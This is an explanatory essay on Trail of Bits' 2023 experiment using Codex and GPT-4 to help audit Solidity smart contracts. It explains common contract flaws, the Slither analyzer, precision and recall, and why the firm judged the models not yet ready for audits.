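# Trail of Bits' 2023 test of Codex and GPT-4 as smart contract auditors

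## What is a smart contract audit, and what tools did auditors have in early 2023?

On 22 March 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits*, a blog post about Toucan, its four-month project to bring an OpenAI language model into its reviews of blockchain code. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to a written request, or prompt. The firm concluded that the technology was not yet ready for security audits. How much we can infer about the models from that conclusion depends on how hard the auditors' work is and how good their existing tools were.

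Trail of Bits is a New York cybersecurity company that reviews clients' software and publishes its own research and tools. One of these tools is Slither, a free program that searches smart contracts for flaws. When the company first announced Slither, it said it used the program in all of its security reviews.

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves assets according to rules in its code. On the Ethereum blockchain, each contract has a fixed address and its own balance of ether, Ethereum's currency, and runs when someone sends a transaction to one of its functions. *Introduction to smart contracts*, on the Ethereum website, compares a contract to a vending machine because the right input guarantees a certain output without a vendor. Programmers write most Ethereum contracts in a language called Solidity.

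Because a contract has no vendor, its users also have nobody to complain to if something goes wrong. Interactions with a contract are irreversible, and developers usually cannot change the code after deploying it. According to the website's security guide, *Smart contract security*, stolen assets are mostly irrecoverable, and flaws in contracts have cost users well over $1 billion in total. In the best-known case, in 2016, an attacker took 3.6 million ether from the DAO, an investment fund run by a contract. Users can also lose money without a theft, as in 2017, when a fault in wallet software from the company Parity permanently locked up more than $300 million of ether. Contracts are easier to attack than most software, because they run in public and their source code is often available to read.

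A smart contract audit is a time-limited expert review of the code for security flaws, usually done before deployment. The same guide warns developers that audits will not catch every bug. Trail of Bits describes auditing as an acquired skill and runs apprenticeships to teach it. It says a good auditor understands finance, programming languages, the internals of the virtual machine that executes the contracts, the conventions contracts use to encode calls to one another, commonly used libraries, and how contracts interact with pricing oracles, the services that supply them with market prices.

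A lending contract shows why one person needs several of these at once. Even if its arithmetic and access rules are correct, a borrower can take out far more than their collateral is worth if the contract reads the collateral's price from an exchange where the borrower can briefly push it up. A reader who knows only Solidity would see nothing wrong in the code. Auditors have a fixed number of days to find such flaws, so a tool that wastes their time harms the audit.

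### Re-entrancy, ownership and integer overflow

Trail of Bits focused its tests on three concepts that the model seemed able to handle. All three are standard in audits; OpenZeppelin (2025), another audit firm, includes them in its description of what auditors look for.

Re-entrancy is a flaw that lets an outside contract call back in before the first call has finished updating its records. The following function, which pays depositors their money back, has it:

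```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is whoever called the function. The first line looks up the caller's recorded balance, the second sends that amount, the third stops the function if the payment failed, and the last sets the record to zero. This is unsafe because the caller may be a contract, and sending ether to a contract can run code that its author wrote. Suppose the vulnerable contract holds 10 ether, of which the attacker deposited 1.

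| Event | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker calls `withdraw` | 1 | 10 |
| `withdraw` sends 1 ether, which starts the attacker's code | 1 | 9 |
| The attacker's code calls `withdraw` again; the record still shows 1 | 1 | 9 |
| The inner call sends another 1 ether | 1 | 8 |
| The inner call finishes and sets the record to zero | 0 | 8 |
| The outer call resumes and sets the record to zero again | 0 | 8 |

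The attacker put in 1 ether and took out 2, and the extra one belonged to other depositors. The attacker can repeat the withdrawal until the contract is empty or the transaction has used up the computation its sender paid for. Moving the last line above the payment fixes this, because the inner call then finds a balance of zero. Solidity's *Security Considerations* recommends, as a general habit, checking first, then updating the records, and only then dealing with other contracts.

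A harder variety of re-entrancy uses more than one function. If the contract also has a `transfer` function that moves a recorded balance to another account, the attacker's code can call `transfer` instead of `withdraw` during the payment and move the stale 1 ether balance to an accomplice, who then withdraws it. Each function may look harmless to someone who reads it in isolation. Re-entrancy is old and well understood, but it still causes losses. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* lists one of $42 million at the trading platform GMX in July 2025.

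Ownership gives one address special powers over a contract, such as creating new tokens or withdrawing fees. The contract stores the owner's address in a variable, and only that address can call protected functions. If the programmer forgets to protect a function that changes the variable, anyone can call it and become the owner.

Integer overflow happens when arithmetic exceeds a number type's limit and wraps round to a wrong value. For example, an 8-bit type has a maximum of 255, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0. An attacker could use this to reduce a week's waiting period to zero. The Solidity team (2020) fixed most cases in version 0.8.0 of the language, released that December, by making such a calculation cancel the transaction unless the programmer switches the check off. Trail of Bits knew this and used overflow only to test the model on older code.

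### Static analysis and Slither

In early 2023, auditors could use software tools to help find these flaws, in addition to reading the code themselves. Some tools run the contract. Trail of Bits' own Echidna, for example, runs it on many generated inputs and checks whether any input makes the contract break a rule set by the user. Others, such as Slither, use static analysis, which checks code for flaws by algorithm without running it. A static analyzer considers all the paths through a program together, whereas a single run follows only one.

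As Feist, Grieco and Groce (2019) describe in *Slither*, the tool starts from the syntax tree that the Solidity compiler produces from the source code, a nested structure of operations and the values they act on. Slither uses the tree to build a control-flow graph for each function, in which nodes are steps in the program and edges show which step can follow which. It then translates the steps into SlithIR, an intermediate representation with fewer than 40 kinds of instruction. One version of SlithIR assigns every variable exactly once, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from. Slither uses this information to identify which functions read or write each variable, which values an outside user can influence, and which functions only the owner can run.

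Slither then runs its detectors, each a module that looks for one kind of flaw. According to the tutorial *How to use Slither to find smart contract bugs*, the re-entrancy detector explores the graph and records calls to other contracts, as well as reads and writes of stored data. It stops when further exploration adds nothing new, then compares the result with known patterns. It would report the `withdraw` function above because the function reads `balances`, then makes an outside call that sends ether, then writes to `balances`.

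Slither handles ownership more crudely. It counts a function as unprotected if it is not the constructor (the code that runs once, at deployment) and does not directly compare the caller's address with anything. Feist and colleagues admit that this rule flags some protected functions and misses some unprotected ones, though they found it effective in practice. For example, a safe function that looks the caller up in a list of approved addresses would count as unprotected because it makes no direct comparison, while a function that compares the caller with the wrong address would pass.

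The open-source version of Slither had more than twenty detectors in 2019, and 93 by the time of *Leveraging Slither and Interval Analysis to build a Static Analysis Tool* (2024). Auditors also use Slither to answer questions about unfamiliar code, such as which functions can change a given variable. Slither has no representation of a contract's purpose. Its detectors look for patterns that someone has written down, and the lending contract with the manipulable price may not match any of them.

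### Precision, recall and the 2019 test

Any tool of this kind reports some flaws that don't exist (false positives) and fails to report some real ones (false negatives, or missed bugs). Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports.

Suppose a contract has 10 real flaws, and a tool makes 20 reports, 8 of which are correct. The tool has produced 12 false positives and missed 2 flaws. Its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A tool can raise its recall and lower its precision by flagging more code, but one that flagged every line would be useless even though it missed nothing.

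False positives waste time because an auditor can't tell a false report from a true one without checking it. If each check takes half an hour, the 12 false reports in the example take six hours. Feist and colleagues point out that with enough false positives, the auditor ends up reviewing the whole contract by hand, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

Their paper compares Slither with three other static analyzers, Securify, SmartCheck and Solhint, on re-entrancy alone. They ran all four on the 1,000 Ethereum contracts with the most transactions for which source code was available, then checked by hand a random sample of the contracts each tool flagged. They counted harmless re-entrancies as false positives. Slither flagged 112 contracts, with a false-positive rate of 10.9%, or a precision of about 89%. Securify's rate was 25%, but it flagged only 8 contracts. SmartCheck flagged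 793, with a rate of 73.6%, and Solhint's rate was 91.3%. Slither took less than a second per contract on average.

The paper also reports tests of the tools on two contracts that attackers had robbed through re-entrancy, the DAO and the payment platform SpankChain. Only Slither found the real flaw in both.

These are good results, with some reservations. Two of the three authors worked at Trail of Bits and were testing their own firm's tool. Many of the contracts shared code, so Slither's false positives came from a few functions that recurred in several contracts. The test also hardly measures recall, because nobody had a full list of the re-entrancy bugs in the 1,000 contracts. The two robberies are the only check on what Slither missed.

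Other researchers got a very different figure. In Doublade's *Evaluations and Analysis on 76354 Smart Contracts*, only about 46 of Slither's 498 re-entrancy reports (9.24%) were correct. The choice of contracts may explain part of the gap. Feist and colleagues deliberately chose heavily used contracts because they considered most contracts on Ethereum little more than tests. The two groups may also have distinguished harmless re-entrancies from real ones differently. The 10.9% error rate applies to one detector, in one 2019 release, on popular contracts, so it can't be taken as a general error rate for Slither, let alone for the version that existed when Trail of Bits compared a language model with it.

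### OpenAI's models in March 2023

Toucan's main model was Codex, which OpenAI (2021) introduced as a descendant of its language model GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it on ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code, and offered it free to developers in a limited trial. It was strongest in Python. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the research paper behind it, describes training on Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The announcement lists about ten languages in which the released model was proficient, not including Solidity. At launch, Codex could take in about 14 kilobytes of Python at a time, roughly a few hundred lines. That is little for a program whose flaws may depend on how distant functions interact.

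OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut down Codex on 23 March, the day after the Trail of Bits post, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. After protests, OpenAI said it would keep the model available to researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported. Most other people could no longer repeat the experiment on the same model.

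The name Codex has since caused confusion because OpenAI reused it in April and May 2025 for two coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks with some independence, and later for models such as gpt-5.3-codex. Trail of Bits tested the earlier Codex, not any of these.

OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, the general-purpose model that then powered the chatbot ChatGPT, as a replacement. It had opened that model to outside developers earlier the same month, at a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, the word fragments such models process (OpenAI, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*). Its successor, GPT-4, came out on 14 March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*), eight days before the Trail of Bits post. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 immediately, but developers who wanted to connect it to their own software had to join a waiting list. Trail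 of Bits ran its few GPT-4 trials by hand in the ChatGPT window.

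## How did Trail of Bits connect Codex to its auditing work?

Trail of Bits built an internal system, Toucan, that sent Codex chains of audit questions. While working on Toucan, the firm also added two optional features to the public version of Slither that sent code to an OpenAI model. The results in the March 2023 post come from Toucan, which was much more elaborate than the public features, so nobody could reproduce those results just by running Slither.

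### What Toucan was for

The idea came from an experiment with Ghidra, a free program for studying software whose source code is unavailable. Akshat Parikh's *Codex Decompiler*, a Ghidra plugin from the firm's 2022 winter internship, sends a listing of a program's machine instructions to OpenAI's models, which turn it back into readable code. The plugin can also use the models to describe the code or look for vulnerabilities in it. Parikh warns that the output can be faulty and inconsistent. Trail of Bits was still very impressed, and wondered whether Codex could help audit Solidity code.

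Errors are a bigger problem in auditing than in this kind of work. Someone reading a slightly wrong decompilation can compare it with the original instructions, but if a model wrongly calls a function safe, the auditor has no specific place to look for the mistake.

Trail of Bits also had a theoretical reason for optimism. Many questions about programs are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every possible program. Static analyzers therefore have to approximate, which leads to false positives or missed bugs. Trail of Bits thought a model might learn to answer such questions with arbitrarily high accuracy, which would make it fundamentally better than algorithmic tools. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a language model is also an algorithm with the same limit. Both kinds of tool can be right about most of the contracts people write, and only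 testing can show which is right more often.

At first, Trail of Bits wanted Codex to find flaws that static analysis can't examine. It planned to ask about how contracts distribute fees, how they use pricing oracles, and about automated market makers, which are contracts that trade assets at prices set by a formula. Codex could describe these concepts in words but couldn't reason about them in code, so the firm instead asked whether Codex could reduce the false positives of static analysis tools such as Slither. Language models work so differently from Slither that they might make different mistakes, in which case one could be used to check the other.

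Such a filter improves precision only if it rejects false reports at a higher rate than real ones. In the earlier made-up example, a contract has 10 real flaws and a tool makes 20 reports, 8 of them correct. Suppose Codex reviews the reports and rejects 9 of the 12 false ones, but also 1 of the 8 real ones. The auditor now has 10 reports to check, of which 7 are real. Precision has risen from 40% to 70%, and recall has fallen from 80% to 70%. At half an hour per false report, the filter has saved the auditor four and a half hours but discarded one real flaw, which may not be worth it if the flaw is serious.

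### The ownership question chain

A team of auditors, developers and machine learning experts built Toucan around a prompting framework, a program that assembles the text sent to the model. They wanted auditors to be able to write new questions without changing Toucan's code. An auditor would write a short settings file containing the questions, with blanks for contract and variable names, and the conditions for when to ask them.

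Trail of Bits published one such chain, about ownership. The following contract has the flaw that the chain looks for:

```solidity
contract Vault {
    address public owner;
    constructor() {
        owner = msg.sender;
    }

    function setOwner(address newOwner) public {
        owner = newOwner;
    }
}
```

Whoever deploys the contract becomes its owner, but `setOwner` doesn't check who is calling.

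Toucan first checks whether the chain applies by searching the contract's state variables, the values a contract keeps between transactions, for a name containing "owner" or "admin", in upper or lower case. If it finds one, it gives Codex background text that explains ownership, with examples, and describes the contract. Models like Codex often do better at a task when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

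Toucan next sends Codex the `can-change` question, which is whether calling one of the contract's functions can change the owner variable without aborting the transaction. Codex must think step by step, answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and name the function if the answer is yes. Toucan sends its other two questions only after a yes.

In `who-can-call`, Toucan prompts Codex to say who can call that function successfully. No finding depends on the answer, and the question seems intended to make Codex write out its reasoning before it reaches a conclusion, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Toucan supplies the opening words of the answer, an instruction to consider the function's code carefully, and Codex continues from there.

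Finally, in `can-non-owner-call`, Toucan prompts Codex to determine whether anyone other than the current owner can call the function successfully. If the output is yes, Toucan records a finding.

The table shows the correct answers for each step of the chain, worked out by hand and not output from Codex, for three versions of the contract. In the second version, `setOwner` begins with a line that stops the call unless the caller is the owner. The third has the same flaw as the original, but the variable is named `controller` instead of `owner`.

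| Step | As written | With an owner check | Variable named `controller` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a variable name contain "owner" or "admin"? | Yes | Yes | No, so the chain never starts |
| `can-change` | Yes, `setOwner` | Yes, `setOwner` | Not asked |
| `who-can-call` | Anyone | Only the owner | Not asked |
| `can-non-owner-call` | Yes | No | Not asked |
| Result | Finding (correct) | No finding (correct) | No finding (missed bug) |

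The middle column shows why `can-change` isn't enough by itself. Owners often have a legitimate way to hand over control, so a changeable owner variable is a flaw only if someone unauthorized can change it.

In the last column, Toucan misses the bug before Codex receives any of the code. Selecting contracts by variable name saves requests, but it relies on programmers to choose the expected names. It can also select too many contracts. A contract with a variable called `tokenOwners`, which records who holds each token, would pass the test even if no address had special powers over the contract.

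A contract with two functions that change the owner could cause another problem, because Toucan prompts Codex to name "the function", in the singular. If Codex names a properly protected one, the later questions are about that function, and Toucan may never check the other, even if it is unprotected.

Toucan probably read contracts through Slither's programming interface. The selection condition uses the Python expression `contract.state_variables`, and the questions use `contract.name`. *API Basics*, Trail of Bits' guide to the interface, lists both names among the properties of a contract. But Trail of Bits hasn't said that Toucan used the interface, and another program could use the same names.

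If the inference is right, Toucan could have used a better way to select contracts. Feist and colleagues describe a Slither feature that shows what a privileged user can do in a contract. Toucan could have looked for any address that the contract compares with the caller's, whatever that address is named.

The framework also let auditors limit a question to certain kinds of contract, such as those that follow ERC-20, the common token standard. They could apply a question to a single function or a whole file, and choose a model for each question.

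### Test data and OpenAI's limits

Trail of Bits had a strict rule against sending clients' code to OpenAI, so the only GitHub projects it ran Toucan on were open-source ones with audit reports that were already public. These reports were convenient for testing because they list flaws that human auditors had found. The team also used the large set of test contracts that comes with Slither and the firm's own teaching material on secure contracts. Some of this code may have been in Codex's training data, which could have affected the scores.

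Even if Toucan had worked, the rule would also have made it hard to use, because a client's code may still be private during an audit. For private code, the firm would have needed the client's permission or a model that ran on the firm's own computers.

OpenAI limited how often a customer could call Codex and how much text each request could contain. Toucan tracked both and combined several questions into one request when possible, but the team still hit the limits often. It was thankful that the requests were free. The explanation of ownership, the examples, the contract and the answer all counted toward the text limit, so a longer contract left less room for the explanation and examples. Trail of Bits hoped that the version of GPT-4 with a higher text limit would ease this.

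### Missing developer tools

Trail of Bits gave three reasons why the technology wasn't ready for audits, two of which concern software tools rather than the model's ability to reason. It said programmers had almost nothing to help them connect a language model to ordinary software, and that they lacked tools for writing and debugging prompts.

Ordinary programs aren't built to handle uncertain answers. The published chain either counts an answer from Codex as a yes or doesn't, however unsure the model was. Suppose Codex answers each yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. Toucan would then report the unprotected `setOwner` only 81% of the time, because the answers to both `can-change` and `can-non-owner-call` must be correct. It would also report the protected version 9% of the time. Trail of Bits wanted programming languages that track such probabilities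 automatically, and found few examples beyond Infer.NET, a Microsoft Research project.

Testing was difficult for a related reason. Unit tests automatically check that a given input produces the expected output, but Codex might answer the same prompt differently on another run, and a newer model might fail on a prompt that worked before. When a prompt failed, the team struggled to find out why, or to tell whether an answer was merely wrong or completely invented. The team wanted a debugger for prompts, a way to run them against very large data sets, and a display of the probability the model assigned to each token.

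By the time the post came out, there were some new tools that could help with this work. OpenAI had just released Evals, for testing models, and Microsoft had a prompting library. Trail of Bits said it would probably use LangChain, an open-source library for chaining prompts, if it were starting again. LangChain had lacked the necessary features when the project began.

These complaints are about the software available in early 2023 and are little evidence of what the models could do. With better tools, the team would have seen sooner which prompts were failing, but it's less clear that Codex would have been any better at re-entrancy. Trail of Bits admitted that it might have been only one or two prompts away from success, and that it stopped because of costs and schedules. This weakens its negative result, though the same could be said of almost any failed attempt to get a language model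 to do something.

### The public Codex features in Slither

Slither 0.9.2 came out on 11 January 2023, about halfway through the Toucan project. Crytic's *Releases* (2024), the version history kept by Trail of Bits' blockchain tools group, describes two new features that used OpenAI's models. One, slither-documentation, writes explanatory comments in Solidity's standard format for every function. The other, the Codex detector, used a model to look for vulnerabilities.

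Both features needed the user's own OpenAI key. Slither normally runs all its detectors, but it ran the Codex detector only if the user added the `--codex` option. Trail of Bits called the features experimental and advised users to read OpenAI's terms of service, especially before using the features on private code. It let users decide whether to do so, though it had already made that decision for its own clients' code.

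Slither rates each detector by the severity of the flaw it looks for and by how much confidence its reports deserve. Trail of Bits' *Public Detectors* gives the Codex detector high severity and low confidence, whereas the main re-entrancy detector has the same severity but medium confidence. Unlike other entries, the Codex entry has no example of an attack, because the detector didn't look for any particular flaw. The entry's only advice is to review the model's message.

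*Usage*, Trail of Bits' guide to running Slither, gives the Codex detector's default model as text-davinci-003. OpenAI lists that model with its general instruction-following models, separately from its Codex models. It cost $20 per million tokens, so checking a contract of 3,000 tokens would have cost about 7 cents. The default settings limited the answer to 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, and set the model's randomness to zero.

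The same release also removed some false positives from Slither's re-entrancy reports, using an ordinary rule rather than a language model. Trail of Bits was trying to get Codex to remove false positives too. Many programmers protect functions with a lock called `nonReentrant`, which blocks a second call until the first has finished. Slither stopped reporting functions with this lock unless it detected a risk of re-entrancy through another function.

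The detector received little attention after that. Crytic lists "minor codex improvements" in version 0.9.3, released two days before the post about Toucan, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of slither-analyzer* shows no work on the detector in versions 0.10.1 to 0.11.3. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. The usage guide still names that model as the default, but also lists an option that Slither gained only in late February 2024, so the detector apparently kept an unavailable model as its default and users would have had to choose another.

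The Codex integration ended after an outsider tried to extend the idea. In the Japanese blog post *SlitherにClaude統合を実装してPRを出した*, Tomita describes writing a similar detector for Anthropic's Claude, partly to avoid OpenAI's charges. Tomita tried it on a contract with two deliberate flaws, a re-entrancy and an unprotected `setOwner`. Claude reported both, but comments in the published contract name them, so the test shows little if Claude could read those comments. Tomita left out the full automatic tests normally required for a new Slither detector because the model's output could change from run to run. Tomita noted that the Codex detector had none either.

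On 5 January 2026 a Slither maintainer at Trail of Bits rejected the contribution. According to the reply Tomita quotes, the maintainers didn't think searching for vulnerabilities with a simple prompt was right for Slither, "at least at the moment", and were also removing the Codex detector. The release notes for version 0.11.4, as copied by NewReleases, list the removal as change 2853 but give no reason. Version 0.11.4 was out by 16 January, when DepScope's *slither-analyzer* already showed the next version.

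The maintainers objected to a simple prompt inside Slither, not to language models in general. Version 0.11.4 also added a file of coding standards for AI assistants working on Slither. Its release notes list no change to slither-documentation.

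## What did the tests find, and do they support the headline?

Toucan did well on short examples and much worse on longer programs. Before building it, Trail of Bits manually prompted Codex to look for flaws that human auditors had already found in open-source contracts. Codex found them after enough work on the prompts, but this was a weak test because the team knew the answers and could reword a prompt until it worked. Results were also fairly good on small examples involving ownership, re-entrancy and integer overflow. But once Toucan could query larger contracts automatically, false positives and invented flaws became too common.

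### Results for ownership and integer overflow

The firm published counts for two of the three concepts. The precision figures and their ranges follow from those counts.

| | Ownership | Integer overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Small examples passed | 6 of 7 | 10 of 11, with 1 false positive |
| Larger programs tested | 8 | 5 |
| Reports on the larger programs | 15 | 12 |
| False positives among them | 4 | 6 |
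| Precision on the larger programs | 73% | 50% |
| 95% interval for that precision | 48–89% | 25–75% |

The small ownership examples had fewer than 50 lines each, and the larger programs had more than 300. Toucan failed the one small example in which ownership changed only through complex logic. In four of the six false overflow reports, Codex either invented the flaw or didn't follow directions. It also invented flaws in some of the false ownership reports.

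The last row of the table gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate which true rates fit a small sample. If a share p of n reports is real, and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For ownership, p is 11/15 and n is 15, which gives 0.686 ± 0.205, or 48% to 89%. The two ranges overlap so much that we can't tell whether Toucan was really better at ownership than at overflow. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the reports as independent, but some came from the same program, where one misunderstanding could produce several false reports.

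It's also unclear how many of the 11 correct ownership reports were flaws. Trail of Bits calls the 15 reports potential changes of ownership, which could include legitimate handovers. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 246 findings from 23 of the firm's audits. Only about 10% concerned access control of any kind, or roughly one per audit. Eleven ownership flaws in eight programs would be a lot by comparison, so some of the 11 may have been harmless. In that case, the 73% partly measures how well Toucan noticed that ownership could change, which is easier than finding a flaw.

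We can't calculate Toucan's recall, because Trail of Bits didn't publish the number of real flaws in the larger programs. Toucan found 11 real changes of ownership in the eight programs, which would be all of them if there were 11 but only a quarter if there were 44. Ressi, Spanò and colleagues (2026), in *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs*, could measure recall because they first labelled 432 contracts by hand. Trail of Bits also didn't report how many findings from the published audit reports Toucan repeated, which would have been a partial substitute.

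Codex may have performed worse on larger programs because it couldn't cope with long code, or simply because flaws are rarer in them, which lowers precision. Suppose a model flags 9 out of 10 flawed functions and 1 out of 10 safe ones. On a test set with 10 of each, it makes 9 correct reports and 1 false one, a precision of 90%. On a program with 10 flawed functions and 190 safe ones, it makes 9 correct reports and 19 false ones, a precision of 32%, even though the model is as good as before.

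Toucan made ten false reports in 13 program tests, each of which covered only one kind of flaw. The rate was 0.5 false reports per program on ownership and 1.2 on overflow. If Toucan had checked for 90 kinds of flaw, roughly as many as Slither later had detectors for, the same rates would have produced between 45 and 108 false reports per program. Checking them at half an hour each would take 22 to 54 hours, a large part of the four person-weeks that the median audit in Groce and colleagues' sample took. Trail of Bits never said what rate would have been acceptable.

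### What Codex got wrong, and what it did well

The prompts fitted the small examples too closely. Trail of Bits compared this to p-hacking, the practice of retrying a statistical analysis until it gives the desired result. The team reached 6 out of 7 on ownership only after thorough work on the prompt, and could usually make it fail by slightly changing the same examples. The scores on small examples therefore mostly show that the team could find a prompt that worked on those examples. The larger programs were a fairer test because the team had settled on the ownership prompt before trying it on them.

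Comments, variable names and small changes in syntax easily misled Codex. It was especially bad at conditionals, the comparisons that decide whether code runs, and often seemed to ignore them and go by the names of functions and variables instead. The following made-up function shows why this matters:

```solidity
function safeSetOwner(address newOwner) public {
    require(msg.sender != owner);
    owner = newOwner;
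}
```

The programmer typed `!=` (is not equal to) instead of `==` (is equal to), so anyone except the owner can take over the contract. A reader who relied on the names would see "safe" and a line mentioning both the caller and the owner, and conclude that the function was protected.

Ignoring comparisons can also cause false positives. An owner check is a comparison, and before Solidity 0.8.0, programmers often used one to protect additions too, stopping the function if the sum was smaller than one of the numbers added. A model that overlooks these lines will report safe code as flawed. This weakness might explain many of the false positives in both tests, though Trail of Bits didn't break them down by cause. Codex wasn't unusual in this respect. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) found that renaming functions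 or variables could also make GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 give wrong answers.

Codex did worse on re-entrancy than on ownership. It could describe a re-entrancy attack in ordinary English but didn't appear to grasp the concept when it had to apply it to code. Explanations of re-entrancy are common online, and a model can reproduce one without looking at any contract, but to find the flaw in `withdraw` it has to work out what the recorded balance is when the outside call happens. Even on ownership, the simplest of the concepts, Codex often failed to connect a change in the `owner` variable with a change in who controlled the contract.

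Codex also tended to answer yes. Toucan recorded a finding when the answer to its last question was yes, so this tendency led to more false positives. Rewording the question so that yes meant "safe" might have led to missed bugs instead.

Codex was good at questions that are hard to define precisely, provided some errors were acceptable. For example, Trail of Bits could ask which functions in a contract manipulate global state without defining "global state" or "manipulate". A programmer could write an exact version of this query for Slither, but asking in plain language is much easier, and the answers were often good enough for trying out an idea. The firm was also impressed that Codex could analyze short pieces of code at all, and thought this could be very valuable for programming languages without analysis tools, where an imperfect answer might be much better than none.

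### The comparison with Slither

Solidity already had good tools, such as Slither. The team ran Slither and Toucan on some simple re-entrancy tests and compared their correct and false reports. The two tools made different mistakes, with some overlap, and the firm called Toucan's results "not encouraging".

Both might miss the flaw in the `safeSetOwner` function above, because Slither's ownership rule accepts any direct comparison with the caller's address.

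The re-entrancy tests may have favored Slither. If they came from Slither's own test set, its developers would already have tuned its detectors to handle those contracts correctly, an advantage Slither wouldn't have on unfamiliar code.

Slither was also an unusually strong competitor. *Turn the Rudder* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested five other tools on 139,424 contracts, and only 34 of the 21,212 contracts that the tools flagged for re-entrancy had the flaw. Toucan's precision of 50% or 73% is far higher, though the figures aren't directly comparable because they concern different flaws and contracts.

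The two tools made different mistakes, which was mildly encouraging for the plan to use Codex as a filter. But when Trail of Bits tried to filter the reports of a prototype Slither detector for integer overflow, Codex couldn't effectively reduce the false positives.

Codex's tendency to answer yes may be the reason. In the earlier example, 8 of a tool's 20 reports were correct. If Codex confirms all 8 and also 11 of the 12 false ones, precision rises only from 40% to 42%, and the auditor has one fewer report to check. Trail of Bits published no figures for the filter and tested it on a prototype detector for a flaw that newer versions of Solidity mostly prevent. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Codex could have filtered reports from Slither's established detectors.

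### GPT-4 and the hiring assessment

Trail of Bits provided much less evidence on GPT-4, running only a few quick trials by hand and reporting no counts. It found GPT-4 considerably better than GPT-3.5 at analyzing Solidity, but still unable to reason about cross-function re-entrancy or, more generally, about how functions affect one another. An example of cross-function re-entrancy is the attack described earlier, in which the attacker's code calls `transfer` while `withdraw` is still running. GPT-4 was also worse than Codex at some tasks, including identifying variables and arithmetic expressions and understanding integer overflow.

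The team had spent months adapting its prompts to Codex, so some of these steps backward may have happened because the prompts didn't suit GPT-4. ChatGPT's default randomness setting may also have affected the results. According to Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 at the audit firm OpenZeppelin, that setting could make ChatGPT answer the same prompt differently each time. A handful of manual trials can't show whether a wrong answer came from a lasting weakness or from chance. Trail of Bits thought GPT-4 might handle these concepts with the right prompts and more context.

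The firm also gave both models an internal blockchain assessment that it occasionally used in hiring. Codex failed it before the Toucan project began. GPT-4 did better but also failed.

The firm had designed this assessment to judge human candidates, so it is the closest the study came to comparing a model with people. But the firm didn't publish the questions, the scores, the pass mark or the share of human candidates who fail. The result suggests that neither model met the firm's standard for a new hire when tested, but it doesn't show how far below the standard they were or whether they did worse than a typical applicant.

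### Did the study show that Codex can't beat humans?

No human auditor worked on the same contracts under the same conditions as Toucan. A direct comparison would have required giving both the same code and a time limit, combining their reports, and having other experts check which flaws were real. That would have been expensive. In Groce and colleagues' sample, most audits involved more than one auditor, and the average audit took six person-weeks and produced 10 findings.

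The headline has reasonable indirect support, because Toucan did worse than Slither, and Slither finds far fewer flaws than the firm's auditors do. The audit reports explicitly credit only four of the 246 findings to a tool, Slither in each case, though tools may have contributed to others. As far as Groce and colleagues could tell, manual analysis alone found all 27 flaws that were both severe and easy to exploit.

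Toucan was also tested on a fairly small part of an auditor's job. Re-entrancy, access control and arithmetic together made up about 17% of the findings. The largest category, at 36%, was data validation, where a contract accepts input it should have checked. Whether this causes harm often depends on what the contract is for, so these flaws are difficult for automated tools.

The weak point of this argument is that a language model could be worse than Slither at finding the flaws Slither is built to detect and still find others that Slither can't. Codex failed the early trials on fee distribution and pricing oracles, which supports the headline, but Trail of Bits did not say how many questions it asked or how it judged the answers.

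Codex may also have seen some of the test contracts or reference material in training. Trail of Bits thought such overlap explained Codex's good results on small examples. GPT-4 may have benefited from similar exposure in tests by Wakabayashi and colleagues, where it solved 19 of 23 security puzzles published before its training data ended but only 1 of 5 later ones. Prior exposure would make Codex's good results less impressive, but it wouldn't weaken the negative conclusion, since it would normally have helped Codex.

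Trail of Bits also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells audits, and its *Evaluating Solidity support in AI coding assistants* (2024) advised programmers to buy an audit if they use AI. Security Boulevard's *We wrote the code, and the code won* credits the Toucan post to Artem Dinaburg, Josselin Feist and Riccardo Schirone, all of whom worked for the firm. Feist had also co-written the Slither paper, so Toucan was competing with a tool that one of its evaluators had helped create.

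But the firm would also have profited from a tool that let its auditors cover more code, and it spent four months building one. It also didn't stay opposed to using AI in audits. Guido writes in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that by March 2026, AI was the first to find about 20% of the bugs the firm reported to clients. I think the missing data are a bigger problem than the firm's motives.

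Outsiders could do little to fill the gap by repeating the tests. Trail of Bits published one question chain but not the full prompts, the list of test contracts or Codex's answers, and OpenAI withdrew general access to Codex the next day. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* explains that a newer model is no substitute because, if it gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the original study was wrong or the models differ.

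Trail of Bits acknowledged much of this. It wrote that its assessment did not meet the standards of scientific research and was meant to decide whether Toucan deserved further work. The evidence was probably good enough for that decision. The firm needed to know only whether Toucan was likely to be worth more of its staff's time, and a tool that produced many false reports and couldn't improve on Slither's gave it little reason to continue.

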